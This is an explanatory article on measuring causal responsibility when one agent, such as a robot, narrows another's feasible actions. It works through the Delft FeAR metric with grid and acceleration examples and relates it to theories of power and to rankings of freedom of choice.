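# Causal responsibility for restricting another agent's options

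## Background: how one agent changes what another can do

Causal responsibility for restricting another agent's options is the part one agent's action plays in narrowing what another agent can do. It arises wherever people, vehicles or robots share a space or a resource, and since 2023 a group at Delft University of Technology has tried to quantify it. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, start from a robot that makes a U-turn across the path of a pedestrian, who slows down to make room. Although the two never touch, the robot seems to have contributed to the pedestrian's slowing down. The example rests on that intuition and on a computer simulation of both as small bodies moving on a plane, not on observations of real pedestrians.

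### Options, choices and payoffs

When a robot turns into a pedestrian's path, it changes what the pedestrian can do. Before the turn, the pedestrian could safely have kept walking at roughly the same pace, but now many movements close to that one would end in a collision. The pedestrian slows down, which is a change in choice, and may also miss a tram, which is a change in payoff. Because options, choices and payoffs all change together, the example is easy to understand but doesn't help much in distinguishing them.

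These effects do not always occur together. If the pedestrian was about to stop anyway to read a message, the robot removes the same movements but doesn't change the pedestrian's choice or time of arrival. A robot that stands well clear and plays a recorded warning may stop the pedestrian without blocking any of their movements. A shop that cuts its prices can take customers from the shop across the street, even though that shop's owner can still do everything she could before.

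*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) measures one agent's influence on another's choices. It uses reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, and gives agents a bonus for shifting the probabilities of another agent's next action. The bonus is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it measures how far the other agent's action probabilities, given what the first agent did, are from their average over what the first agent might have done. If a robot turns half the time, and a pedestrian slows with probability 0.9 when it turns and 0.1 when it does not, the average probability of slowing is 0.5 and a turn earns the robot about 0.53 bits.

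In one of the simulated games used by Jaques and colleagues, an agent trained this way moved only when it was going after an apple, so its movement signalled to a neighbour that an apple lay outside the neighbour's field of view. This changed the neighbour's plans a good deal but hardly changed its options. The bonus also does not account for whether the influence benefits anyone, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out. Jaques and colleagues found that the bonus raised the group's total reward in both of their games, but they concede that an agent may be able to influence another non-cooperatively.

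The mathematics of multi-agent learning can already represent one agent's influence on another's payoffs, since each agent's reward may depend on what the others do. Social psychologists have studied power in a similar form, in experiments that Pratto (2020) describes as letting participants control other people's outcomes. The political theorist Keith Dowding uses a related notion of "social power", which he defines as the ability to deliberately change another actor's incentive structure (quoted in *power and luck*, 2012). Someone can do this without removing any of the actor's options, for example by offering a bribe.

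The line between removing an option and making it worse is not always clear. A pedestrian can physically walk into the robot, but George and colleagues count that step as infeasible because collisions are something to avoid. Their notion of an option therefore already includes a judgement about which outcomes are bad. The victim of a mugging can also physically hold on to the wallet, so whether the mugger has removed that option or only made it much worse depends on where one draws the line. Collision is a reasonable place to draw it in traffic, but it gives no guidance about muggings.

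### Replacing one action and holding the rest fixed

In this literature, an agent is anything that selects actions, such as a pedestrian, a robot, or a car together with its driver. The state describes the scene at the start. In the 2025 Delft model, it lists the fixed obstacles and every agent's position and velocity. All agents then act simultaneously, each taking one action for a short time window. In the Delft model, that action is a constant acceleration. The joint action is the list of everyone's actions, written A = (a₁, a₂, …, aₖ) for k agents. In the Delft simulations, the state and the joint action together determine where each agent goes and which agents collide.

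The counterfactual test for causal influence works on that list:

1. Keep the state as it was.
2. Replace the action of one agent, the actor, with some alternative, and leave every other entry in the list alone.
3. Compare the two cases with respect to the affected agent.

The comparison depends on the kind of influence being studied. For influence on options, one checks every movement the pedestrian might make for collisions, first with the robot turning and then with it going straight on. Any difference between the two sets of collision-free movements is due to the robot, because nothing else has changed. Feasible action-space reduction (FeAR), the Delft measure, expresses that difference as a share.

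The test changes one agent's action and holds every other agent's action fixed, so it can miss influence that passes through someone else's reaction. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, describe a blue car that pushes into an intersection, a yellow car that slows down because of it, and a red car behind the yellow one that has to slow down as well. Intuitively, the blue car affects the red car too. But if the blue car waits and the yellow car still slows down, the red driver has the same options as before, at least when the blue car never comes near the red car's path. Holding reactions fixed seems reasonable for a single instant in which everyone moves at once, but it fits badly with several seconds of people responding to each other. The 2025 paper lists sequences of actions as future work.

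Jaques and colleagues wanted to measure the other agent's reaction, so they let it vary instead of holding it fixed. They held fixed what that agent observes and the rule by which it responds. Two researchers can therefore both use a counterfactual test to report a "causal influence" of the robot on the pedestrian, yet mean different quantities.

The test can also be applied to more than one actor. In *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) replace the actions of a whole group at once while everyone outside the group carries on. This matters when two agents block the same movements.

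### Why "what if it had not acted?" has no clear answer

The test needs an alternative action, which is obvious in many textbook cases. If someone throws a rock and breaks a bottle, the alternative is not throwing it. Formal models of responsibility often use this kind of comparison, so that an action is pivotal if the outcome would not have happened without it.

Agents who are physically present in traffic "cannot choose not to act", as George and colleagues put it in 2023, because not moving and not stopping both affect everyone nearby. For a car on a motorway, "not acting" could mean several things. It could mean keeping the same speed and direction, which is probably how a physicist would define it. It could mean standing still, which is a drastic thing to do on a motorway. It could also mean removing the car from the scene, but then every agent restricts the others simply by having a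 body, and even a person waiting at a kerb counts as restricting passers-by.

These readings give different verdicts on the same behaviour. George and colleagues simulated two agents on crossing paths and compared each manoeuvre with holding a constant velocity. An agent that slowed down left the other fewer feasible movements because it stayed in the way for longer, while speeding up left the other more because the agent cleared the crossing sooner. Braking was the restrictive choice here, though many people would think of it as the harmless default. It may not be restrictive in other settings. The same paper contrasts a shopper who stands still in a supermarket aisle to look at the shelves, which is perfectly acceptable, with a driver who stops in a fast lane.

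The Delft approach compares the actual action with the baseline action, the one that norms lead people to expect, rather than with not acting. This makes the test usable, and it also means that the calculation depends on a norm even before blame is considered.

### Kinds of responsibility

George and colleagues open their 2023 paper with an automated vehicle that brakes abruptly for a child who has walked onto the road. If another car then hits it from behind, it is hard to say who is responsible, partly because "responsible" has several senses and the people involved may be responsible to quite different degrees in each.

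Causal responsibility concerns only what made a difference to an outcome. The vehicle's braking contributed to the crash, and so did the child's step into the road and the speed of the car behind. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or praise. Judging it usually requires knowing what the agents knew, what they intended, whether they could have done otherwise and what they owed to others. A small child may be a cause of the crash without being to blame for it. Legal liability concerns who must answer in law, for instance by paying for the damage, and it varies between legal systems. Role responsibility comes with a position. A parent is supposed to watch the child and a safety operator is supposed to watch the vehicle, whether or not anything goes wrong.

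In their discussion, George and colleagues claim that an agent without causal influence cannot bear blame, moral responsibility or legal liability, so causal responsibility is necessary for all of these, though never sufficient. In their introduction they say only that it "can be" a prerequisite, and this weaker claim looks right. Many legal systems hold employers liable for harm that an employee does at work, even where the employer did nothing to cause it, and a person can have a role responsibility before there is any effect they could have caused. The stronger claim is more plausible for blame, although even there omissions, such as the parent's failure to look, have to count as causes.

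Most formal models assign responsibility for an outcome, such as a crash. These models would not cover the robot and the pedestrian, whose encounter had no reportable outcome. The Delft papers assign causal responsibility for the affected agent's trajectory (in the 2023 version, for the agent's state and safety), so they also apply when two people meet and walk on without incident.

Backward-looking responsibility concerns actions that agents have already taken, such as those that narrowed a pedestrian's options a moment ago. Forward-looking responsibility, as George and colleagues use the phrase, concerns actions that an agent might take next, and a robot could use it to pick a less obstructive route. The calculation is the same for both, but the forward-looking version requires predicting what everyone else will do, so its accuracy depends on that prediction. Philosophers often use "forward-looking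 responsibility" to mean a duty to ensure that something happens. A robot's estimate of how much it would restrict a pedestrian does not by itself create such a duty.

### Older accounts of power

Political theorists discussed much the same relation, under the name of power, long before there were metrics for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) sorts the main definitions into two groups. Some theorists define power as power *over* others. Robert Dahl wrote in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. This test is already counterfactual, but it concerns B's choices rather than B's options. Others, including Thomas Hobbes and Hanna Pitkin, define power as the capacity *to* do something, which is much closer to a set of options. Restriction connects the two ideas, because one agent exercises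 power over another by reducing what the other has the power to do.

The closest precursor to the Delft idea is probably Thomas Wartenberg's *The Forms of Power* (1990), which treats power over a person as a constraint on the environment in which that person acts. This view requires knowing only how the robot changed the situation the pedestrian had to act in, whereas Dahl's requires knowing what the pedestrian would have done without the robot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wartenberg regarded power-over and power-to as fundamentally different concepts, so he might not have accepted the connection drawn above.

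Other writers look beyond pairs of individuals. On what the encyclopedia calls the systemic conception, whole social systems structure what people can do, and there may be no single actor to identify. Pratto proposes that power comes from a person's capacities combined with what the environment allows. On this view, a flight of steps would be as relevant as another person to what someone in a wheelchair can do.

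Wartenberg's account also led to an early attempt at formalisation. Balzer (1992), in *A theory of power in small groups*, set out to express it in logical notation, found that he needed different basic concepts, and said plainly that the result was not a reconstruction of Wartenberg. In his basic model, person i exerts power over person j when three conditions hold:

- i performs some action, and j later performs another.
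- i intends j to perform that later action, while j at first has no such intention.
- At least one of them believes that the first action partly causes the second.

Balzer's account of power depends mainly on intention and belief, and leaves out the environment, which was central to Wartenberg's. If neither the robot nor anyone who built or operated it meant the pedestrian to slow down, no one exerted power in Balzer's sense, however little room the pedestrian had left. The Delft measure requires only the agents' positions and movements and a baseline action for comparison, not their intentions or beliefs.

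## Counting the actions left open: the FeAR measure

Feasible action-space reduction (FeAR) applies the counterfactual test by counting collision-free actions. George and colleagues first defined it in 2023 for a grid world, a simulated floor of square cells, where the counting is easiest to follow. The values below come from small scenes the Delft group simulated or from arithmetic on the formula.

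On the grid, an agent has 17 possible actions. It can stay where it is, or move one, two, three or four cells up, down, left or right. All agents move at the same time, each at a constant speed, so an agent that covers four cells travels four times as fast as one that covers a single cell. Agents that collide on the way stop in the last cell that was safe. A move that would take an agent off the map also counts as a collision, so walls reduce an agent's options in the same way other agents do.

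### The formula

Call the actor i and the affected agent j. The calculation needs two numbers:

- n is the number of j's moves that are feasible when every other agent does what it actually did.
- n₀ is the number of j's moves that are feasible when i takes its baseline action and the rest still do what they actually did.

FeAR is the difference between them as a share of n₀:

FeAR(i→j) = Z[(n₀ − n) / (n₀ + ε)]

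If the baseline action would have left j with ten moves and the actual action leaves seven, FeAR is 3/10, or 0.3, and the actor is assertive. If the actual action leaves eleven, FeAR is −0.1 and the actor is courteous. FeAR is zero when both actions leave j the same number of moves, which is always true if the actor takes its baseline action.

The division accounts for agents that have few moves whatever their neighbours do. For example, George and colleagues did not want to hold the neighbours of an agent in a dead end responsible for the walls. The tiny positive number ε prevents division by zero. The function Z clips values to the range from −1 to 1, so anything above 1 becomes 1 and anything below −1 becomes −1. The group's 2026 paper prints Z as min(−1, max(x, 1)), which equals −1 for every x. This is evidently a slip for max(−1, min(x, 1)), which matches the 2023 definition.

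The upper clip never changes the score, because a count of moves can't fall below zero and so the fraction can't rise above 1. The fraction reaches 1 (give or take ε) when the actor leaves the affected agent no feasible moves but the baseline action would have left some. George and colleagues would then give the actor complete causal responsibility. Because of the lower clip, an actor that takes someone from four moves to twelve scores −1, the same as one that takes them from four to eight.

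Sometimes the baseline action would leave the affected agent with no moves. If the actual action leaves it at least one, the tiny denominator makes the fraction hugely negative, and the clip raises it to −1. If the actual action also leaves none, FeAR is zero. George and colleagues defend this zero in their 2025 paper by arguing that agents should not be responsible for what they could not have avoided. That seems right when no action by the actor would have helped. But FeAR is also zero when the actor could have helped by doing something other than its baseline action. For example, a car scores zero if it drives on as expected and leaves a cyclist with no way out, even if swerving would have opened one.

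### Feasible action-space remaining

The Delft papers lay out FeAR values in a square table, with a row for each actor and a column for each affected agent. This leaves the diagonal, where actor and affected agent are the same. George and colleagues fill it with a different quantity, which they write with the same symbol but suggest calling "feasible action-space remaining":

Remaining(j) = Z[n / (m₀ + ε)]

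Here n is again the number of feasible moves that j actually has, and m₀ is the number it would have if all the other agents took their baseline actions at once. A value of 1 means that j has at least m₀ moves, and 0 means that it has none. The scale runs in the opposite direction from FeAR, since a higher value means that the agent keeps more of its moves. The 2025 paper also interprets this value as the agent's causal responsibility for its own trajectory, on the grounds that an agent with fewer alternatives has less control over where it goes.

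In 2026 George and colleagues described this self-term as 1 minus the FeAR of all the other agents together. This follows from the definitions, because the share of moves lost, (m₀ − n)/m₀, and the share left, n/m₀, add up to 1. The relation fails when the others have on balance been courteous. If they leave j with eleven moves where their baseline actions would have left ten, the share left is 1.1, but the self-term is clipped to 1. The self-term can therefore show that the others have jointly reduced j's moves, but not that they have jointly increased them.

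### Two agents in a corridor

The simplest example in the 2023 paper has two agents in a corridor one cell wide. Agent 1, on the left, has two free cells to its left and then a wall. One empty cell separates agent 1 from agent 2, which has at least four free cells to its right. The baseline action for both is to stay where they are. If the norm were to move along, the same steps would score differently.

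If agent 1 stays, agent 2 has six feasible moves: staying, moving one cell left, or moving one, two, three or four cells right. It cannot move two cells left because agent 1 is there. If agent 2 stays, agent 1 has four feasible moves: staying, moving one or two cells left, or moving one cell right. These counts, six and four, are the two values of n₀.

Now let each agent take a single step:

- Agent 1 steps left. Its old cell comes free, so agent 2 can also go two cells left and has seven moves. FeAR(1→2) is (6 − 7)/6, or −0.17.
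- Agent 1 steps right, into the gap. Agent 2 can no longer go left at all and has five moves. FeAR(1→2) is (6 − 5)/6, or 0.17.
- Agent 2 steps right. Agent 1 can now go two cells right as well as one, and has five moves. FeAR(2→1) is (4 − 5)/4, or −0.25.
- Agent 2 steps left, into the gap. Agent 1 loses its only move to the right and has three moves. FeAR(2→1) is (4 − 3)/4, or 0.25.

George and colleagues combine these steps into three encounters.

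| Encounter | FeAR(1→2) | FeAR(2→1) | Remaining(1) | Remaining(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving apart | −0.17 | −0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Both moving right | 0.17 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Approaching | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

(The text of the 2023 paper swaps the last two self-terms. By its own formula, agent 1 keeps three of four moves and agent 2 keeps five of six.)

Every step in this example adds or removes one move. The scores differ in size only because agent 1 has fewer moves to start with, so one move is a quarter of its options but a sixth of agent 2's.

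When both agents move right, agent 1 steps into the gap as agent 2 moves away, so they don't collide. Agent 1 is still assertive because its move prevents agent 2 from stepping back. When the agents move towards each other, they collide in the gap, but agent 1's score is still 0.17. The collision doesn't change the score because FeAR measures agent 1's effect on agent 2's options, not danger, and that effect is the same in both cases.

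### From steps to accelerations

In the 2025 version, George and colleagues use constant accelerations instead of the 17 moves, since people and robots don't choose from such a short list. Each acceleration has a strength, from zero to some maximum, and a direction, which can be any angle. The possible actions therefore form a rectangle, with strength along one side and direction along the other, and the task is to find how much of it is safe.

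The procedure for one affected agent goes like this:

1. Divide the rectangle into cells by cutting the range of strengths and the range of directions into equal parts. Each cell then holds accelerations that are much alike.
2. Divide the time window into short intervals. For each interval, take the square box around an agent at the start and at the end, and draw the smallest shape without dents that encloses both. This shape, a convex hull, covers the ground the agent passes over.
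3. Work out the hulls for the four accelerations at the corners of a cell, and draw one larger hull around all four of them.
4. If the larger hull overlaps an obstacle, or another agent's hull in the same interval, mark the whole cell as infeasible.
5. Add up the volumes of the cells that are still safe.

The formula uses that sum in place of the count, once with the actor's actual acceleration and once with its baseline acceleration. A cell's "volume" is its range of strengths times its range of directions. All the cells have the same volume, so it cancels when one sum is divided by the other. The continuous version therefore counts cells instead of moves, and it gives a gentle nudge the same weight as a violent swerve.

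The cells introduce a small bias. A cell fails if any part of its hull overlaps something, so the procedure rejects some accelerations that would have been safe. Finer cells reduce this error but require more computation. As in the grid, agents that collide stand still for the rest of the window, so a crash between two agents can clear or block the way for another.

### The two-agent cases

In the following cases the baseline action is zero acceleration, so each agent is expected to keep its speed and direction.

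For the robot that makes a U-turn in front of a pedestrian, George and colleagues report a FeAR of 0.3 from robot to pedestrian and −0.1 from pedestrian to robot. The robot's turn makes the pedestrian's safe volume 30% smaller than if the robot had continued straight. Most of the lost options are low accelerations, with which the pedestrian would have carried on much as before. The pedestrian slows down, which makes the robot's safe volume 10% larger. The self-terms are 0.7 for the pedestrian and 1 for the robot.

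These numbers fit the intuition that the robot cut in and the pedestrian made room. But the word "courteous" is a little generous, because a pedestrian who jumps back in fright, freeing space that walking on would have taken, also counts as courteous.

The 2025 paper next puts agent 1 behind agent 2, both moving the same way, and varies what they do:

- Agent 1 slows down and agent 2 speeds up. Each makes room for the other, and both score −0.1.
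- Agent 1 speeds up and agent 2 speeds up too. Agent 2 can no longer slow down safely and loses half its options, so agent 1 scores 0.5. Agent 2 still scores −0.1.
- Agent 1 speeds up and agent 2 brakes lightly, with a third of the strength, and they collide. Agent 1 scores 0.5 again, and agent 2 now scores 0.2, because it has taken away agent 1's chance to accelerate.

As in the corridor, the crash makes no difference to agent 1's score.

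In the crossing case from the background, agent 1 scores 0.1 when it slows down on its way across agent 2's path and −0.2 when it speeds up. George and colleagues contrast this with the common tendency to blame whoever goes faster. If agent 1 had been further from the crossing, speeding up might have brought it there just as agent 2 arrived, and the signs would presumably have been reversed.

FeAR can also be calculated when two road users' paths never meet, unlike some older traffic measures such as time-to-collision and post-encroachment time. Time-to-collision is the time left before the two would hit each other if they carried on as they are. Post-encroachment time is the time between one of them leaving a spot and the other arriving there. George and colleagues simulate two agents that accelerate past each other in opposite directions on paths that don't cross. Agent 1 accelerates harder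 and scores 0.2, and agent 2 scores 0.1. The scores reflect that each agent left the other fewer safe ways to change course than if it had kept its speed.

### What follows from the formula

**Asymmetry.** FeAR(i→j) and FeAR(j→i) come from different pairs of counts, so they can differ in size and even in sign. In the second following scene, one agent scored 0.5 and the other −0.1. A single action can also affect two neighbours differently. The 2023 paper has a grid-world intersection where agent 1 is behind agent 2, and agent 3 comes down from above across agent 2's path. With staying as the baseline, if agent 2 moves one step forward, it gives agent 1 more room (−0.2) and doesn't affect agent 3. If it moves two steps forward, it also gets in agent 3's way (0.2).

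In a larger experiment in the same paper, George and colleagues generated 10,000 random scenes with four agents on a lane ten cells long. They measured how much the agents in each scene affected each other by summing the squared FeAR values. In the scene with the largest sum, nobody collided. All the agents were moving forward, each assertive towards those ahead and courteous towards those behind. In the scene with the smallest sum, three agents stayed put and the fourth drove into the end of the lane, which affected the others no differently from staying put.

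**The affected agent's own action doesn't change the score.** Both counts cover every action that agent could take, whichever one it actually takes. At the intersection, agent 1 drives four cells forward towards agent 2. If agent 2 stays, agent 1 runs into it from behind. If agent 2 moves up one cell, nobody collides. If it moves up two cells, it hits agent 3. Agent 1 scores 0.7 in all three cases. The 2025 paper repeats the exercise with accelerations, and again the two agents on either side keep their scores (0.2 and 0.1) whatever the middle agent does.

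FeAR gives an actor the same score whether the affected agent reacts well or badly, which is one of the measure's better features. A near miss and a crash get the same score if the actor closed off the same options. Explaining why a crash happened also requires knowing what the affected agent did, which the score does not include.

**The actor's score depends on what third parties do.** Agent 1 scores 0.7 for its four cells while agent 3 is crossing, but 0.4 for the same four cells if agent 3 stays put. Agent 2 has more moves available when agent 3 stays put, so the ones agent 1 takes away are a smaller part of the total. When agents 1 and 3 both move, agent 3 scores 0.6 for its effect on agent 2. The two scores then add up to 1.3, so they can't be shares of a single total. Each calculation takes the other agent's intrusion as given and measures the loss against the few moves that remain.

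**Removing the same number of moves gives a higher score when the agent would have had fewer to begin with.** Taking two moves from an agent that would have had ten gives 0.2, while taking two from one that would have had four gives 0.5. George and colleagues find the same effect when they add walls to the second following scene and lane boundaries to a three-agent scene, which raises the scores in both. Most people would probably agree that it is worse to block someone who already has few options.

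Restrictions from obstacles or other agents raise an actor's FeAR score only if they remove a smaller share of the moves the actor blocks than of the affected agent's moves overall. George and colleagues state the amplification as a general rule, without this condition. Suppose the affected agent would have ten moves and the actor blocks two of them, giving a score of 0.2. If a wall removes six of the other eight, the score rises to 0.5. If the wall instead removes only the two moves that the actor blocks, the agent has eight moves with or without the actor's interference, and the score falls to zero. If a second agent blocks those two moves in place of the wall, the result is overdetermination, where each agent hides the effect of the other.

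A gain in options changes the score more than the reverse loss, because the denominator is always the baseline count. Cutting someone from ten moves to five gives 0.5, while taking someone from five to ten gives −1. This affects sums and averages of scores. If a robot cuts one pedestrian's options from ten to five and raises another's from five to ten, the two have fifteen options between them either way, but the average score is −0.25, which makes the robot look considerate overall. Dividing by the larger count would give 0.5 and −0.5 and would need no clipping, but the score would no longer be a simple share of what the baseline action allows.

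FeAR depends only on how many actions are open to the affected agent. If a robot moves from a pedestrian's left side to the right, it may block three movements and open three others. The totals are equal, so FeAR is zero, even if the pedestrian wanted to turn right. A score of zero is therefore possible even when the actor has changed which actions are open to the affected agent.

### Time, history, bodies and computing

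In the grid world, FeAR covers a time window of one move. In the continuous version, the analyst has to choose the window's length, which affects the result. Over a very short window, hardly any acceleration leads to a collision, so nearly every action is feasible and the scores are close to zero. A longer window includes more collisions, but makes it less plausible that each agent keeps a constant acceleration throughout. The maximum acceleration also matters, since a higher limit adds hard swerves and emergency stops to the options. George and colleagues advise considering what the agents can physically do and how far ahead they plan when choosing these settings.

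FeAR leaves out what happened before the window, which can produce verdicts that are hard to accept. Suppose a driver has closed to within a few metres of the car in front and now holds a steady speed. With constant velocity as the baseline, that driver matches the baseline exactly and scores zero, although the car in front can't brake safely. The short distance is part of the starting state, so it affects both counts equally. An analyst could score the approach in a series of earlier windows, but each would start from the position reached in the one before. FeAR also leaves out the affected agent's history. If a driver has steered into a tight spot and has few options left, everyone nearby who takes one away will get a high score.

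The 2025 version models each agent as a point with a box around it and ignores which way it faces, so agents can accelerate sideways as easily as forwards. This is acceptable for pedestrians and some robots, but a car can't move sideways, so the calculation includes options that it doesn't have. All agents also have the same range of accelerations, although a pedestrian's would differ from a delivery robot's and differ much more from a lorry's. George and colleagues name orientation and the movement limits of vehicles as future work. Their 2023 version also assumes that agents have perfect information, whereas real drivers often don't see each other until late.

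George and colleagues write in their 2023 paper that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of agents, which rules out use in real time. By the published formula, this seems to be an overestimate for scoring one encounter that has already happened. Scoring requires, for each affected agent, one count for the actual joint action, one for each other agent's return to its baseline action, and one for the return of all of them together. The number of counts therefore grows only with the square of the number of agents. For eight agents, this makes at most 72 counts of 17 moves each, or 1,224 simulated moves.

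Comparing every joint action the agents might have taken requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of agents. Four agents with 17 moves each have 83,521 joint actions, and eight have nearly seven billion. Scoring every possible group of actors also requires exponentially growing computation, since the number of groups doubles with each agent added.

The continuous version takes more computation per count because it replaces 17 moves with a rectangle of cells and checks each cell in every interval. George and colleagues consider it too slow for a robot that has to decide while it is moving. They propose computing FeAR offline for many scenes and using the results to train a faster model that approximates it.

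## What counts as an option

FeAR counts every collision-free action once, so its score is only as good as that count. Economists who study freedom of choice asked what such a count measures long before anyone applied one to traffic. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proves that ranking sets by the number of options they contain is the only method that satisfies three plausible axioms. Pattanaik and Xu call this a "naive principle", but anyone who rejects it must also reject at least one of the axioms.

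### Why three axioms lead to counting

Let X be a finite list of all the options under discussion, and let A and B be non-empty sets of options from that list. Write A ≿ B if A offers at least as much freedom of choice as B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ~ B if the two offer the same. The ranking has to be transitive, so if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. The axioms are:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. Someone with a single option has no choice, whatever the option is.
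- Strict monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y are different. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Independence: if x belongs to neither A nor B, then A ≿ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≿ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets doesn't change which one ranks higher.

To see how these combine, compare {walk, cycle} with {bus, tram}. Indifference gives {walk} ~ {bus}, and adding cycling to both sides gives {walk, cycle} ~ {bus, cycle}. Indifference also gives {cycle} ~ {tram}, and adding the bus to both sides gives {bus, cycle} ~ {bus, tram}. By transitivity, {walk, cycle} ~ {bus, tram}, regardless of what the options are like.

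The general proof builds up from smaller sets to larger ones. Suppose all sets with n options rank equally, and take two sets with n + 1. If they share an option, remove it from both. The remaining sets rank equally, and by independence they still do when the shared option is added back. If they share no options, compare each with a third set that has n options from one and one option from the other. This third set shares an option with each of them, so it ranks equally with both. So sets of equal size always rank equally.

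Adding the same options to both sides of {x, y} ≻ {x} shows that one more option always moves a set up the ranking. When two sets differ in size, the larger one contains a subset the same size as the smaller one. That subset ranks equal to the smaller set, and the remaining options rank the larger set higher.

The theorem only ranks sets of options. It would support the claim that a robot left a pedestrian with fewer options, but not the claim that the robot removed 30% of them. Measuring each set by the logarithm of its size would give the same rankings, but a cut from ten moves to five would then be a 30% reduction and a cut from four to two a 50% reduction. FeAR gives 0.5 for both. FeAR's share therefore also assumes that each option adds the same amount, however many there already are.

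FeAR's highest score also requires the empty set, which the theorem leaves out. In *Freedom*, lecture slides on these rankings, Ryan (2012) adds the empty set by convention and ranks it below every nonempty set.

### Options that are worthless or nearly the same

Under the indifference axiom, a pedestrian who can only keep walking has as much freedom of choice as one who can only jump into a canal. The axiom is defensible if freedom of choice means having a choice, because neither pedestrian has one. The economist Amartya Sen objected that three options a person finds dreadful don't offer as much freedom as three she finds excellent, and that a measure of freedom therefore can't ignore what people have reason to value.

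Strict monotonicity applies even to worthless options, so it is less safe than it looks. If a ticket machine starts letting passengers pay double for the same tram ride, their option sets grow. Perhaps this is a tiny gain in freedom, but combined with the other two axioms, strict monotonicity implies that the option to pay double adds exactly as much freedom as a new tram line would.

Independence is hard to accept when options resemble each other. Suppose one commuter can travel only by train and another only by blue bus. By indifference, they are equally free. A red bus then starts running for both of them, on the blue bus's route and timetable. By independence, they are still equally free, but the first commuter can now choose between train and bus, while the second can choose only between buses of different colours. The red bus is an option for both, but how much freedom it adds depends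 on the options they already had, which independence does not allow.

In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) compared the counting rule with a rule based on the range that a set of options covers, then looked for ways to settle conflicts between them. The rules can conflict when, for example, a pedestrian has nine possible directions, numbered from 1 on the far left to 9 on the far right. One robot leaves directions 1, 5 and 9 open, and another leaves 1 to 5 open. The second robot leaves more options, but they all lie to the left or straight ahead. If range means the distance between the extremes, the first robot leaves twice the range. FeAR would rate the second robot as less restrictive, because FeAR has no term for how far apart the remaining actions are.

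In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the philosopher Ian Carter defends measuring freedom without reference to value. If freedom mattered only because of the particular things one is free to do, we could add up the value of those things and would learn nothing more from the amount of freedom. Carter argues that freedom also has value apart from them, partly because people don't know what they will want later or which choices will turn out well. If he is right, we need a measure of freedom that isn't already a measure of value. A measure weighted by value would also make it hard to say that someone has plenty of freedom but little of it worth having, which seems a sensible description of some people.

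This is a good argument for having a value-free measure, but not for using it for every purpose. Such a measure suits causal responsibility fairly well, because what a robot did to a pedestrian's options shouldn't depend on whether the pedestrian liked them, but it is a bad way to decide how much the pedestrian has to complain about. FeAR is also less neutral than Carter's measure, which includes actions that nobody would want to perform, such as those that end in a collision.

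### How the count depends on dividing up actions

Carter measures available action by its physical extent in space and time, not by counting named options. This should solve much of the red bus problem, since two buses on one route take people to the same places at the same times. It also responds to a difficulty that the theorem doesn't address, because Pattanaik and Xu take the list X as given and their axioms don't determine whether "take the bus" is one entry on it or two.

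The grid version of FeAR, which George and colleagues returned to in their 2026 work on groups, has the same difficulty. Suppose an agent in the open has all 17 moves available and an actor blocks the four to the right. The score is 4/17, or 0.24. If the list of moves contained only stay, up, down, left and right, the score would be 1/5, or 0.2. If the original list also allowed half-cell steps, but only to the right, the actor would block eight of 21 moves and the score would be 0.38. The half-cell list is contrived, but the original has quirks too, such as leaving out diagonal moves.

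In the continuous version, the choice of list becomes a choice of coordinates. George and colleagues use strength and direction, and multiply the two ranges to get a weight. One could equally describe an acceleration by its forward and sideways parts, as on ordinary graph paper. Each possible acceleration is then a point on a disc, with zero acceleration at the centre. Suppose the maximum is 2 metres per second squared, and split the disc at strength 1:

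| Accelerations | Weight in FeAR | Area in ordinary coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 0 to 1 | 1 × 2π = 2π (half of the total) | π × 1² = π (a quarter) |
| Strength 1 to 2 | 1 × 2π = 2π (half of the total) | π × (2² − 1²) = 3π (three quarters) |

An actor that blocks every acceleration below 1 therefore scores 0.5 in FeAR but would score 0.25 by area. FeAR weights a small patch of the disc in inverse proportion to its distance from the centre, so a patch at strength 0.2 counts ten times as much as an equal patch at strength 2. At the centre, the cells for all directions describe almost the same movement, which is to carry on as before. The robot that makes a U-turn scored 0.3 mainly by removing low accelerations, so its score would probably be lower by area.

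The choice of coordinates can reverse the sign of the score. Suppose the actor's baseline action leaves all of the weak accelerations and half of the strong ones safe, while its actual action leaves half of the weak ones and 80% of the strong ones safe. With FeAR's weights, the safe total falls from 1.5 to 1.3 (in units of 2π), so the actor scores 0.13 and counts as assertive. With weighting by area, the total rises from 2.5 to 2.9 (in units of π), so the same actor scores −0.16 and counts as courteous.

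If the options were places instead of actions, they would be measured by area. An agent that holds an acceleration of strength a for T seconds ends up ½aT² away from where it would otherwise have been. Over two seconds, the weak accelerations lead to a disc of end points with a radius of 2 metres, and the strong ones lead to a ring around it with three times the area. George and colleagues prefer to count actions because, with more complicated movements, several paths could lead to the same place, and they want to count each path. They accept that in their current model every end point corresponds to exactly one action. The two counts still differ, because equal ranges of strength don't lead to equal areas.

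FeAR gives gentle accelerations more weight than violent ones. This looks like a by-product of convenient coordinates, though it may bring the measure closer to what pedestrians care about, since they use gentle accelerations far more often. In their 2023 paper, George and colleagues say they treat all of an agent's actions as equally likely. That is clear for 17 moves, but for a continuous range "equally likely" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the coordinates, a problem known as Bertrand's paradox. Weighting each action by how often people choose it would remove this ambiguity, but it would require a model of behaviour, which George and colleagues set out to avoid.

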